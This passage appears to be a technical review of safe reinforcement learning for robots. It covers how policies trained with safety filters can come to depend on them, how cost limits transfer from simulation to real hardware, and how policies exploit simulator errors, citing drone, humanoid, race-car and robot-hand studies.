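A safety filter corrects unsafe actions before they reach the motors. Engineers often leave it on during training too, since it prevents most crashes and can speed up learning. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained simulated drones with and without one. The drones trained without a filter broke a constraint on about 83% of training steps. Those trained with the filter, a penalty for triggering it, and safe starting positions did so on about 0.2%. However, a policy trained this way may be safe only while the filter is attached.

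### One training step

Suppose the wheeled robot is half a metre from the painted circle, and its filter limits the approach speed to 0.5 m/s at that distance. The policy outputs a velocity of 2 m/s toward the circle and 1 m/s sideways. The filter replaces this with the nearest velocity that passes its test. The simulated robot moves at the new velocity, and the policy receives the reward for that movement.

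Yang and colleagues, who developed the CBF-RL method, compute the correction with a single formula, which is much faster than solving an optimization problem at every step:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{\max(0,\; b - a\cdot v)}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a, \qquad a = \nabla h, \quad b = -\alpha h$$

Here $v$ is the proposed velocity, $h$ is the distance to the circle, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot may approach (1 per second in this example). The unit vector $a$ points directly away from the circle. Since $a\cdot v = -2$ and the limit $b$ is $-0.5$, the formula adds 1.5 m/s away from the circle. The robot therefore approaches at 0.5 m/s and keeps all of its sideways speed.

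The filter limits how fast the robot can approach the circle but never stops it from getting closer. In the step-by-step version of the rule, the clearance after $k$ steps must be at least $\rho^k$ times the clearance at the start. With $\rho = 0.9$ and a starting clearance of 1 metre, the robot can be about 12 centimetres from the circle after 20 steps ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$) and less than 1 centimetre from it after 44.

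The correction formula comes from the continuous-time rule, while a simulator moves the robot in jumps. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error for a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly:

$$h_k \ge (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)^k\, h_0 - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t}$$

$\Delta t$ is the length of a time step, and $\mu$ is the largest error from treating $h$ as a straight line over one step. The bound assumes that $h$ is smooth and that the filtered robot stays within a bounded region.

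A robot driving at 1 m/s along the inside of a round wall with a radius of 2 metres moves slightly outward with each straight step. With $\alpha = 1$ per second and steps of 0.1 seconds, the last term is about 2.5 centimetres, so the robot could end up that far past the line. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the longest that Yang and colleagues consider typical, the term is about 2.5 millimetres. The discretization error is therefore small in simulation, but the bound doesn't cover motor lag or slipping wheels.

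The training algorithm must also credit the reward to either the proposed action or the executed one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues record the proposed action, which in effect makes the filter part of the environment. They say that algorithms such as PPO, which learn from the current policy's own actions, have to do this. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) instead credited PPO agents with the executed action in a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task. (Run time assurance is a name for safety filters and similar monitors.) The agents docked in at most about 2% of runs with any of four filters. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that constant corrections near the limit prevented the agents from exploring other options.

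### Why free corrections teach nothing

If the policy loses no reward when the filter corrects it, training gives it no incentive to learn the constraint. At half a metre from the circle, for example, proposals to approach head-on at 0.5, 2 or 10 m/s all produce the same movement and earn the same reward, so training does not favour 0.5 m/s, the only one of the three speeds that is safe without the filter.

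Random exploration can even favor unsafe proposals. Suppose the filter caps approach speed at 0.5 m/s, the reward rises with approach speed, and training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s to each proposal. A policy that aims for exactly 0.5 m/s averages about 0.42 m/s, because the noise often lowers its proposal and the filter removes any increase above the cap. A policy that aims for 2 m/s moves at 0.5 m/s practically every time, so it earns more reward, but it will drive straight into the circle if someone removes the filter. This can happen even if the policy has no representation of the filter as an obstacle.

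The filter also leaves the policy with little feedback on the consequences of bad proposals. In the navigation task that Yang and colleagues used, the robot loses 1 point for a collision, but a filtered robot hardly ever collides during training, so the penalty has almost no effect on what it learns.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for each correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use the squared size of the correction:

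$$r' = r - w\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}}\rVert^2$$

With this penalty, proposing 0.5 m/s earns more reward than proposing 2 m/s, because both produce the same movement but only the second is penalized. They argue that the best policy should therefore never trigger the filter, although training may not find that policy. The exploration example suggests one reason a small $w$ might not be enough: the policy can still gain by aiming a little past the limit.

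Yang and colleagues add a safety reward with two parts. The first falls in proportion to how badly the proposal breaks the filter's condition, and the second falls from 0 toward −1 as the correction gets larger. In their navigation task they multiply the sum by 100. With the same formula, the wheeled robot would lose about 250 points for proposing 2 m/s at half a metre, compared with the 20 it gains for a full-speed step toward the target, which would give it a very strong reason to learn the constraint.

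### Removing the filter

Yang and colleagues trained four versions of a policy that steers a simulated robot around obstacles to a goal, then tested them in 1,000 random layouts. A test counted as a success if the robot reached the goal without hitting anything.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety reward | not reported | 51.4% |
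| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter performs almost perfectly with the filter on, but with it off, it does worse than a policy trained without one. Nearly all of the improvement in tests without the filter comes from the safety reward. Adding the filter during training raises success in these tests by less than one percentage point over the reward alone, although it also prevents collisions during training and speeds up learning. The filter helps more when the robot's motion is randomly disturbed. The policy trained with both the filter and the reward then succeeds in 91.7% of tests without the filter, compared with 87.6% for the reward-only policy.

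The gap between 38.7% and 51.4% is too large to be due to chance in which layouts were sampled. Random variation between training runs could still explain it, because the paper gives a single success rate for each version and doesn't report how much that rate varies across runs.

The drone results are stronger evidence. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, follow a figure-eight for five seconds. It earned up to 1 point at each of 250 steps for being close to its target position. They set the position limits 5% inside the extent of the figure-eight, so perfect tracking would have violated the limits. Their filter used a model of the drone to check that each action left it a safe path over the next 20 steps. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting states.

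| Training | Correction penalty $w$ | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never filtered | none | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filtered | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filtered | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filtered | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filtered | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A return of 11.2 is very poor. It averages 0.045 points per step, which the drone would get by staying about 1.2 metres from its target the whole time. The never-filtered policy returned 222.1 under the same conditions, so training with the filter and a weak penalty made the policy far worse when it ran without the filter. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 almost completely fixed this and reduced the return with the filter on by less than 2%.

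However, return measures tracking, not safety. Every policy violated the constraints once the filter was turned off, even those trained with the largest penalties, though larger penalties led to fewer violations. The policy trained with $w = 10$ had learned to fly without the filter but had not fully learned to stay within the constraints.

### Why dependence appears only sometimes

Hamilton and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, training 880 agents across 88 configurations, with ten random seeds per configuration. A seed fixes the random choices made during training. They tested every agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off, and found that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter.

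On a pendulum-balancing task, PPO agents that received credit for their proposed actions performed equally well with and without the filter, and they triggered no corrections during testing. Agents that received credit for the executed actions instead triggered about 28 corrections per run, and their average return fell from 851 with the filter to 307 without it. In a harder docking task, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s, because arriving faster counts as a crash. The filter enforces a speed limit that tightens as the distance shrinks, so an agent can thrust toward the target and rely on the filter to brake.

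The table shows how often PPO agents docked in two dimensions. Two of the filters switch to a backup controller when the agent is about to leave the safe region. The third, as in CBF-RL, makes the smallest correction that keeps the agent in that region.

| Filter | Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller, with predicted paths | Never filtered | 73% | 27% |
| | Filtered | 92% | 34% |
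| | Filtered, with penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Backup controller, with a fixed safe region | Never filtered | 60% | 47% |
| | Filtered | 85% | 83% |
| | Filtered, with penalty | 88% | 89% |
| Smallest correction, with a fixed safe region | Never filtered | 61% | 37% |
| | Filtered | 96% | 23% |
| | Filtered, with penalty | 93% | 80% |

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its performance drops sharply when the filter is turned off. By that standard, some agents trained without a filter would count as dependent too, since success in the first group fell from 73% to 27%. A drop shows that an agent's success relies heavily on the filter, but not that training with the filter caused that reliance. For that, agents trained with a filter have to do worse on their own than agents trained without one. They did with the smallest-correction filter (23% against 37%) but not with either backup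 controller.

Even the 14-point difference may be noise. The never-filtered agents in the three groups had nominally identical training, but they docked on 27%, 47% and 37% of runs without a filter. In a fourth group, the figure was 20%.

Hamilton and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the seed, and cite the large standard deviations in the dependent groups as evidence that only some agents became dependent. This evidence is weak for success rates, because the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail outcome depends only on its average. A success rate of 34% gives the reported standard deviation of 0.47 whether all ten agents succeeded about a third of the time or three almost always succeeded and seven almost never did. A breakdown by seed would show which was the case.

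Agents can also complete a task while behaving unsafely. When run without their filter, the filtered agents that docked on 83% of runs broke the speed limits on about 155 steps per run. Agents trained with a penalty for triggering the filter broke them on only about one step per run. With the smallest-correction filter, however, agents trained with the penalty still broke the limits on about 153 steps per run. Hamilton and colleagues subtracted only 0.001 points for each step on which the filter intervened, compared with a bonus of 1 for docking, and left larger penalties to future work. The drone results suggest that larger penalties would have helped.

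### Oscillating or getting stuck at the edge

A policy and a filter can also work badly together while both are running. One such problem is chattering, in which the policy drives the robot toward a limit, the filter pushes it back, and the policy tries again as soon as it can, so the robot jerks back and forth near the limit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure this by how sharply the commands change from one step to the next. A drone trained without a filter scored 16.4 when they attached one for testing. Drones trained with the filter scored 9.4 with a correction penalty of 0.1 and 3.0 with a penalty of 100.

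Penalizing constraint violations during training can also reduce chattering. A drone that trained without a filter but lost 1 point for each violation scored 3.2. Changing the filter during testing so that it took the next two corrections into account, instead of one, reduced chattering for every policy.

The robot can also get stuck at the edge of the painted circle. If the target lies directly behind the circle, the controller drives the robot straight toward it, and at the edge the filter removes the inward part of that velocity. If no sideways velocity remains, the robot stops. Control engineers call such a resting point an equilibrium, and this one is unwanted because the robot hasn't reached its target.

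Whether the robot stays stuck depends on the controller. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 metre and its centre is 2 metres from the target, so the stuck robot is 3 metres from the target. After a small bump along the rim, the controller's forward pull tends to slide the robot further around the circle, while its sideways correction pulls the robot back. The bump frees the robot if the controller responds equally strongly to forward and sideways errors, but the robot returns to the same spot if the controller responds more than three times as strongly to sideways errors.

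Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, train the controller and filter together to remove these traps. They simulate the filtered robot from many starting points and adjust both parts so that it ends up closer to the target. In a test with five obstacles, the original controller had three unwanted resting points that attracted the robot. After training, the only unwanted resting points left were unstable, so a small disturbance would free the robot, and every sampled run reached the target. The method also worked in two simpler layouts. With a single round obstacle and a controller of this type, one unstable resting point is the best possible outcome.

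These were planar simulations with simple linear controllers, and the method has not yet been demonstrated on neural networks. Still, the results give a good reason to train with the filter on, since a controller designed without considering the filter may work well by itself but get stuck once the filter is added.

### Strategies that a filter makes possible

A filter may also let a policy learn things that would otherwise be too risky to try. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it before checking the robot's state again. Longer holds save computation and communication, but the robot can't respond to anything during them. Their filter, which they call a shield, predicts the state at the end of the hold. If the predicted tilt is too large, a conventional balancing controller takes over with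 the shortest possible hold, and the policy loses 100 points.

On a simulated pendulum, policies trained with the shield held each command for an average of 0.385 seconds, compared with 0.266 seconds for policies trained without it. When Haroon and colleagues gave the conventional controller a fixed hold matching the shielded policy's average, it lost control within a few seconds on the pendulum and two other simulated systems. They also replaced the shield with an adjustable penalty of the kind used in Lagrangian methods. On a simulated quadrotor, the resulting policies exceeded the tilt threshold on 35.4% of steps, even though their holds were shorter.

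Haroon and colleagues compared the shielded policies with separately trained policies. They didn't remove the shield from a policy that had trained with it, so their results don't show whether the shielded policies would fail without it. Their comparison without a shield also dropped the 100-point penalty, so it can't separate the effect of the override from the effect of the penalty. The shield intervened on only about 0.4% of the pendulum policy's steps. Those interventions might have prevented a fall, or the policy might have recovered without them.

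When the pendulum had 30% less mass than in training, the shield took over on about 30% of steps and the average hold fell to 0.246 seconds, but every run stayed stable. A policy that barely uses its filter under familiar conditions can therefore need it often under others. However, a shield isn't always needed. On a more detailed quadrotor model with a different training algorithm, the adjustable penalty produced equally long holds and no violations.

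### When dependence matters

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't regard dependence as a problem in itself, because they assume that the filter will always be there. On this view, the policy and filter are one system, so it makes little sense to test either alone. The results with the filter on support this. The filter-only policy of Yang and colleagues succeeded in 98.8% of tests, compared with 99.0% for the policy that also had a safety reward. With the filter on, drones trained with it also tracked their path better than drones trained without it.

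The difference appears when the filter may fail. Suppose it is missing on one run in ten, perhaps because the computer can't produce a correction in time. Based on the success rates that Yang and colleagues report, the filter-only policy would succeed on about 92.8% of runs and the policy with the safety reward on about 98.4%. If the filter were missing on one run in a hundred, the figures would be 98.2% and 98.9%. The safety reward doesn't measurably lower the success rate when the filter works, so there is little reason to train without it.

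Correction penalties help if the filter is missing but not if it is wrong, because they teach the policy to satisfy the filter's test, along with any errors in it. If the filter places the rim of the circle 10 centimetres too far in, a policy trained with a large penalty learns to stop at the wrong line. The filter allows this approach, and the policy has no independent information that would make it stop sooner. Correcting the error would require training that includes real collisions or separately measured harm.

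### What remains untested on hardware

Yang and colleagues trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with both the filter and the safety reward, then ran it on the real robot without the filter. They removed the filter because a humanoid has limited onboard computing power, and because a filter that relies on noisy estimates of the robot's position can make bad corrections. The robot located obstacles with a camera, treated each one as a cylinder, and avoided them even when the operator's commands would have taken it into them.

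For stairs, they defined $h$ as the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, so that the robot would learn not to catch its toes. The robot had no camera view of the stairs and relied on sensing its own body. It climbed 30-centimetre steps, but clipped its feet and stumbled on them when its policy was trained without the CBF terms. It also climbed outdoor concrete stairs of several sizes.

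These demonstrations show that a policy can carry a learned constraint onto hardware without a filter, but not how reliably, because Yang and colleagues report no success rate over repeated trials. The stair training also included a modified reward for lifting the feet and a penalty for hitting things with them, which may account for part of the improvement. Yang and colleagues also ran no filter-only policy on the robot, which is the most important limitation for the question of dependence.

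Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did the reverse, flying real Crazyflies with the filter on. Out of a possible 375 points, the best drone trained with the filter scored 316.1, and one trained without it scored 263.5. Another drone trained without the filter, but with points deducted for violations, scored 311.7 and flew more smoothly, so most of the benefit was available without training on the filter.

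The real flights also show how hard it is to know that a filter is correct. This filter's guarantee requires a bound on how far the drone's actual state can differ from the model's prediction after one step. The largest difference was 0.0205 in simulation and 0.1267 on the real drone, though these numbers are only roughly comparable because they come from different models and mix units of position, speed and angle. Because there were many outliers, the researchers set the bound at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations, although the largest error they had measured was about two and a half times that. They also let the filter exceed its limits on the drone's state, at a penalty, when it could find no fully safe action. These choices were sensible for getting a drone to fly, but the formal guarantee didn't cover some of what the drone had already done.

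The other three studies used only simulation. None of the five trained a policy with a filter and little or no penalty and then ran it on a real robot with the filter off. None deliberately gave a real robot's filter a wrong model to see whether policies that rely on the filter fail sooner than policies that don't. The Crazyflie would suit both experiments. Researchers could fly the policies trained with penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10 in a netted room, first with the correct filter, then with its position limits shifted by a few centimetres, and then with no filter.

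## What happens to safety margins when the model is wrong

A safety filter has a wrong model if it misplaces the rim of the painted circle. A policy trained in simulation depends on many more assumptions, about grip, mass, motor strength and delay. The harm from an error in these assumptions depends partly on how close the robot already was to the edge.

### Five centimetres or one

Suppose the wheeled robot drives past the circle with a normally distributed random error in its position, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If it aims to pass 5 cm from the line, it has 2.5 standard deviations of room and crosses the line on about 0.6% of passes. If it aims to pass 1 cm away, it has half a standard deviation of room and crosses on about 31%. Over ten independent passes, the chance of crossing at least once is 6% at 5 cm and 97.5% at 1 cm.

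A wrong simulator can also shift the robot's average position. If the real wheels grip less than the simulated ones, the robot may drift toward the circle on every pass. The table shows how often the robot crosses the circle when a constant drift is added to the same random error.

| Intended distance from the line | No drift | 2 cm drift | 6 cm drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 31% | 69% | 99% |
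| 5 cm | 0.6% | 7% | 69% |
| 10 cm | almost 0% | 0.003% | 2% |

With no drift, the number of crossings mostly reflects how close the robot meant to pass. With a 6 cm drift, even a robot that left a sensible 5 cm crosses on most passes, and it makes more sense to blame the model. To find out which explanation fits a real failure, researchers have to run a bold policy and a cautious one under the same error. (Real errors also tend to have more outliers than a normal distribution, as the Crazyflie flights showed, so the smallest percentages here are probably too low.)

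Training, rather than the designer, usually sets how far a robot aims to stay from a line it should not cross. Suppose the safety limit allows the robot to cross on 0.6% of passes, and its position error has a standard deviation of 1 cm in the simulator but 2 cm on the real floor. A policy that uses the whole allowance in the simulator aims 2.5 cm from the line. On the real floor that is only 1.25 standard deviations, so the robot crosses on 10.6% of passes, about 17 times the allowance. A policy that left some of its allowance unused in the simulator, and happened to aim 5 cm away, would still meet the limit on the real floor.

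### How selection favors underestimated costs

So far we have assumed that the simulator's error is the same for every policy. In practice, the error varies with the robot's behavior, and training chooses among behaviors.

For example, a robot might have nine candidate policies for crossing the painted room, three at each real cost of 15, 25 and 35. The riskier policies earn more reward. In each group of three, the simulator underestimates one policy's cost by 10, gets one right and overestimates one by 10.

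| Real cost | Reward | Simulated cost, 10 too low | Simulated cost, correct | Simulated cost, 10 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 25 | 8 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| 35 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 45 |

The simulator's nine errors average zero, but it underestimates the cost of the six policies that meet a simulated limit of 25 by an average of 3.3. Three of those six have a simulated cost of exactly 25. The one with the highest reward has a real cost of 35, so choosing the best policy that meets the limit selects the one whose cost the simulator underestimates most.

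This last step requires that reward rises with real risk, even where the simulator misses that risk. Speed often raises both. A faster robot covers more ground in simulation and in reality, but it may slide into the circle only in reality. If reward were unrelated to real cost, choosing the highest-scoring policy would not raise the expected underestimate above the average of 3.3.

With the simulated limit lowered to 15, the best policy that passes has a reward of 8 and a real cost of 25, which is acceptable. The simulator still underestimates this policy's cost by 10, so the lower limit leaves room for the selection effect but doesn't remove it.

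### A bound on the real cost

Engineers commonly deal with simulator errors through domain randomization, which trains one policy across many simulators with different friction, mass or motor strength. When training includes a limit on safety cost, the usual version applies that limit only to the average across the simulators. A real robot that behaves like the simulators with higher safety costs can therefore exceed the limit.

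As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive an upper bound on how bad this can get:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D(\hat p_\xi, p^*)(s,a)\big]$$

The first term is the average simulated cost, where $\xi$ denotes one simulator's physical parameters. In the second term, $D$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's predicted next state and the real one, which is roughly how far the predictions would have to move to match reality. The constant $L_C$ is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. The proof splits the difference in total cost into one-step differences, then uses $L_C$ to convert each one into a distance.

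At $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so small errors can have a large effect. If future cost can rise by 10 per metre and the simulators misplace the robot by 1 cm per step, the second term is $99 \times 10 \times 0.01 = 9.9$. A policy with a simulated cost of 25 could then have a real cost of almost 35. This is a worst case, since real errors often cancel.

The distance is an average over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, so a policy can shrink the second term by staying away from situations that the simulators handle badly. Nobody can compute $D$ without data from the real robot, however. As and colleagues therefore substitute the disagreement between simulators and add it to the cost:

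$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \kappa \sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

At each step, $n$ simulators with different parameters predict the next state from the same state and action. The penalty is the variance of their predictions, summed over the components $j$ of the state and multiplied by a weight $\kappa$. In a task where a cart swings up a pole, the variance was greatest when the pole was nearly upright and the cart pushed hard, which is when small differences in mass or motor strength matter most.

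Disagreement between simulators is an imperfect substitute for measuring model error, because simulators that share an error can agree with each other. The formal guarantee assumes that real dynamics are close to the randomized mixture, and it includes an error term that adding more simulators doesn't remove.

As and colleagues also construct a small example in which ordinary domain randomization must fail, and it happens to separate the two explanations neatly. The agent picks one of two actions, then stays forever either in a state with a reward and cost of 1 per step or in a state with neither. Suppose the bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 in every simulator and the cautious one with probability 0.5. In reality the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 59.4, the costs are:

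| Action | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| Cautious | 49.5 | 59.4 |

The simulators underestimate the cost of both actions by 9.9, so the selection effect doesn't affect the result. Training picks the bold action because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation. Despite the same error, the cautious action still meets the limit in reality.

### The race car and the walking robot

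As and colleagues tested their method on a remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a target among three round obstacles. The safety cost was the car's kinetic energy for each step inside an obstacle's radius and 1 for each step outside the rectangular arena. A fast collision therefore counted as worse than a slow one, unlike in most of the benchmarks.

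In the experiments by As and colleagues, the Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. Each step incurred a cost of 1 if any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range. They chose this threshold because the legs can hit each other before a joint reaches its end stop, which can make the robot fall or damage it. They could also measure joint angles reliably on the real robot. Since the cost starts well before the end stop, the robot can exceed the cost limit by using the outer range too often, without anything breaking.

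On both robots, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real machine, while policies with the disagreement penalty stayed within it. Because As and colleagues plot the limits and measured costs without listing the values, the direction of this result is clearer than its size. They tested each policy in five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. The Go1 result held with two training algorithms.

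The penalty did not reduce reward much. On the Go1, penalized and ordinary policies lost a similar amount of reward in moving from simulation to reality. On the car, the penalized policies did better, because the ordinary ones often overshot the target. A third method, RAMU, followed the commands on only 12% of Go1 trials and fell on the rest, but it trained in a single simulator, so this result is weak evidence of how cautious it was.

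An ordinary randomized policy has $\kappa = 0$, so these trials compare a less cautious policy with a more cautious one on the same robot with the same simulator errors. They show that avoidable behavior, as well as simulator errors, caused the violations. The penalty also changes where the robot goes and how fast, so the trials don't establish that leaving more budget unused would have been enough to prevent the violations.

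Some evidence suggests that the choice of behavior matters. In six simulated tasks, As and colleagues trained policies under one set of dynamics, tested them under another, and measured how much the cost under the test dynamics exceeded the cost in training. In every task, the excess was larger for ordinary randomized policies than for penalized ones. Because the simulators were the same for both, the larger excess means that they predicted cost less accurately for the ordinary policies' behavior. The selection effect would produce this difference, but it could also arise because the penalized policies moved more gently.

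Even modest changes to the robot could make a policy unsafe. In a navigation task, the test robot was at most 5% heavier than the training robot, with up to 40% less joint damping and slightly different motor strength. Ordinary randomized policies broke the safety limit on this task and the other five. In a simulated version of the race car, widening the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9 didn't make the ordinary policy safe either, because the training simulators left out the forces between tire and ground, and varying the throttle can't reproduce them.

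Choosing $\kappa$ takes some knowledge of the real robot. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large weight and lowering it over successive real trials until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first trial can be safe without any real data if the starting weight is large enough. Later trials then move the policy back toward the budget boundary, now as measured on the real robot. The lowest positive weight they tried on the car, 45, already met the limit and reached the target.

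### Lowering the limit in simulation

A simpler remedy, called constraint tightening, is to train with a lower limit than the real one. In tests by As and colleagues on the real race car, simulated limits of 7.5 and 0 both reduced the car's safety cost, but it stayed above the real limit.

The limit of 0 is a poor test because the training algorithm never found a policy that met it. Other algorithms have had similar trouble with zero limits. The result at 7.5 is more informative and suggests that the model error was larger than the margin, like the 6 cm drift past a 5 cm margin. As and colleagues add that tightening is wasteful even when it works, because a margin large enough for the situations the simulator gets most wrong also restricts the robot where the simulator is accurate.

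Tightening a safety limit is more promising when engineers know what the simulator leaves out. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, Luo, Chen and Liu (2026) trained two robot arms to lift a component by its handles. A training run ended if the distance between the grippers changed by more than 2 cm from its starting value, which kept the force below 30 newtons in simulation. But the simulator omitted a small coupler in each gripper, so a policy that stayed within 2 cm might still squeeze the real component too hard.

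Luo and colleagues trained the existing policies for another 200,000 steps with limits of 1.5 cm and 1 cm, rather than rebuilding the simulator. The final policies lifted the real component in about 24 seconds without squeezing or tearing it. If squeezing becomes harmful at a 2 cm change, a 1 cm limit leaves room for a coupler that shifts the grip by up to 1 cm. A fixed margin suits this sort of fixed geometric error.

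Still, it is unclear how much the tightening contributed. Luo and colleagues report no force measurements from the real arms and no results for the original 2 cm policy on those arms. They also smoothed the commands, because the policy issued four per second and the arms needed twenty, and blocked any command that differed too sharply from the previous one. The study illustrates a sensible precaution but does not compare bold and cautious policies.

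Mestres and colleagues suggest tightening the limit for a different reason. A training algorithm estimates a policy's cost from a finite number of runs, and the estimate may be biased. They prove that if training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability the cost never exceeds its limit by more than $\bar c$, a bound that combines the bias with the sampling error. Lowering the limit by $\bar c$ therefore keeps the cost within the original limit with the same probability. The guarantee applies only to the environment that supplied the runs, which in their experiments was a simulator. The difference between simulated and real cost requires a separate margin, because $\bar c$ covers only errors in estimating the simulated cost.

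The policies for the G1 humanoid and the Crazyflie drone relied on domain randomization to handle the difference between simulation and hardware. Training varied contact friction, pushes and sensor errors for the humanoid, and thrust, drag and delays for the drone. On hardware, the drone avoided two obstacles that moved toward it. The hardware demonstrations are qualitative and the violation rates come from simulation, so neither can show how a less cautious policy would have performed under the same physical errors.

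Stricter limits, such as those on tail risk or on every run, don't replace a margin either, because training still measures them in the simulator. The Saute RL method aims to keep every run within budget, but a pole-balancing policy that As and colleagues trained with it still broke the limit under changed dynamics until they added a large enough disagreement penalty.

### What unused budget is worth

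Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, work out how much room a policy has left when it moves to the real world. Let $d$ be the real limit, $d_{\text{sim}}$ the limit used in training, and $\varepsilon$ a bound on how much the simulator's errors can change the policy's cost. A policy that meets the simulated limit then satisfies

$$d - J_c^{\text{real}} \;\ge\; (d - d_{\text{sim}}) - \varepsilon$$

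The left side is the policy's slack, the part of the real limit it leaves unused. If the policy uses the whole simulated limit and the simulator underestimates its cost, the slack is less than $d - d_{\text{sim}}$. If the two limits are equal, the slack is negative.

Slack also makes a policy easier to check. Tangri and Calliess test a new policy before it runs on the real system, using recorded runs of an older policy known to be safe. They reweight those runs by how likely the new policy would be to take the same actions. If the new policy turns left twice as often as the old one in some state, a recorded left turn there counts double. They approve the new policy only once an upper bound on its real cost falls below the limit.

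When random variation dominates, the number of runs needed to show that a policy meets its limit is roughly proportional to $1 + \sigma^2/s^2$, where $s$ is the slack and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reweighted cost. If $\sigma$ is 20, cutting the slack from 10 to 2 raises this factor from 5 to 101. A safe policy that is just inside its limit may therefore take too long to approve.

The Dejavu method was tested on three simulated tasks, with a second simulator standing in for reality. The training simulator was deliberately set to understate the risk. In the HalfCheetah task, for example, the "real" motors were 10% to 30% stronger than the training ones, so the robot could break its speed limit more easily. Dejavu kept the share of unsafe deployments within the allowed 10% over the whole sequence of updates. It also earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe,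 one of which was SPiDR.

The proof of the guarantee assumes that the method's cap on very large weights never takes effect, but on HalfCheetah the capped weights kept only 80% of their total on average. This biases the estimated cost downward and makes approval too easy. The good results there therefore rest more on Tangri and Calliess's separate evaluations than on the proof.

The most useful result for separating the two explanations comes from CPO, which trained directly in the "real" environment, so simulator error could not affect it. It earned the most reward of the four methods but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. Updating a policy close to its limit can evidently cause violations without any model error. The experiments contain no comparable case for model error, because every policy trained in the optimistic simulator had either a disagreement penalty or a test before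 deployment.

### Exploiting the simulator without a cost limit

A policy trained without a cost limit can also fail because its model is wrong. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand on an arm to do eight tasks, such as screwing in a lightbulb and pushing a ball into a goal. They began with policies that imitated human demonstrations on the real robot, then improved them in simulation in several ways.

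The FPO method let training change the policy freely. SCORE, the method the paper proposes, froze the imitation policy and trained a second network to choose among the actions that policy could already produce, with small corrections. The table gives success rates.

| Task | FPO, simulated | FPO, real | SCORE, simulated | SCORE, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screw in a lightbulb | 99.8% | 37.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
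| Push a ball into a goal | 91.1% | 20% | 50.4% | 60% |
| Pick up a credit card | 68.1% | 0% | 82.2% | 80% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 61.8% | 17.8% | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The real tests often used easier starting positions than the simulated ones, which helps explain why SCORE did better in reality and makes FPO's drop more striking. The ball task is the clearest case of selection. FPO found a strategy that scored far higher than SCORE's in simulation and far lower on the robot. It struck the table hard and trapped the ball using contact physics that existed only in the simulator. In the lightbulb task, FPO twisted so hard that it pulled the stand off the table. The real tests had only 15 trials per method for the ball and eight for the lightbulb, but the averages show the same pattern.

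Yu and colleagues also varied how strongly another method, RialTo, penalized departures from the demonstrated behavior. On one task, a weak penalty produced a dangerous strategy, and a very strong one preserved the original policy's mistakes. With the best penalty in between, RialTo succeeded on 60% of real trials, compared with 30% for the original policy and 100% for SCORE. This again compares bold and cautious policies under the same simulator errors, but the cautious policies here stay close to behavior that people had demonstrated on the real robot, rather than keeping away from a cost limit.

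These are success rates, so they don't measure safety directly. The reward counted success and subtracted small penalties for joint speed and abrupt actions. It did not include the force of the hand on the table or the stand. A more accurate simulator might have made the ball trick fail, but the reward still would not have directly penalized forceful contact.

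## Robots that respect penalized limits and overload other hardware

The reward for the robot hand that pulled a lamp stand off a table contained no penalty for forceful contact. Rewards for walking robots have similar gaps. Motor overheating in these robots is the best evidence from real hardware, because researchers have run the same robot on the same task with and without a penalty for heat.

### What rewards penalize and what they leave out

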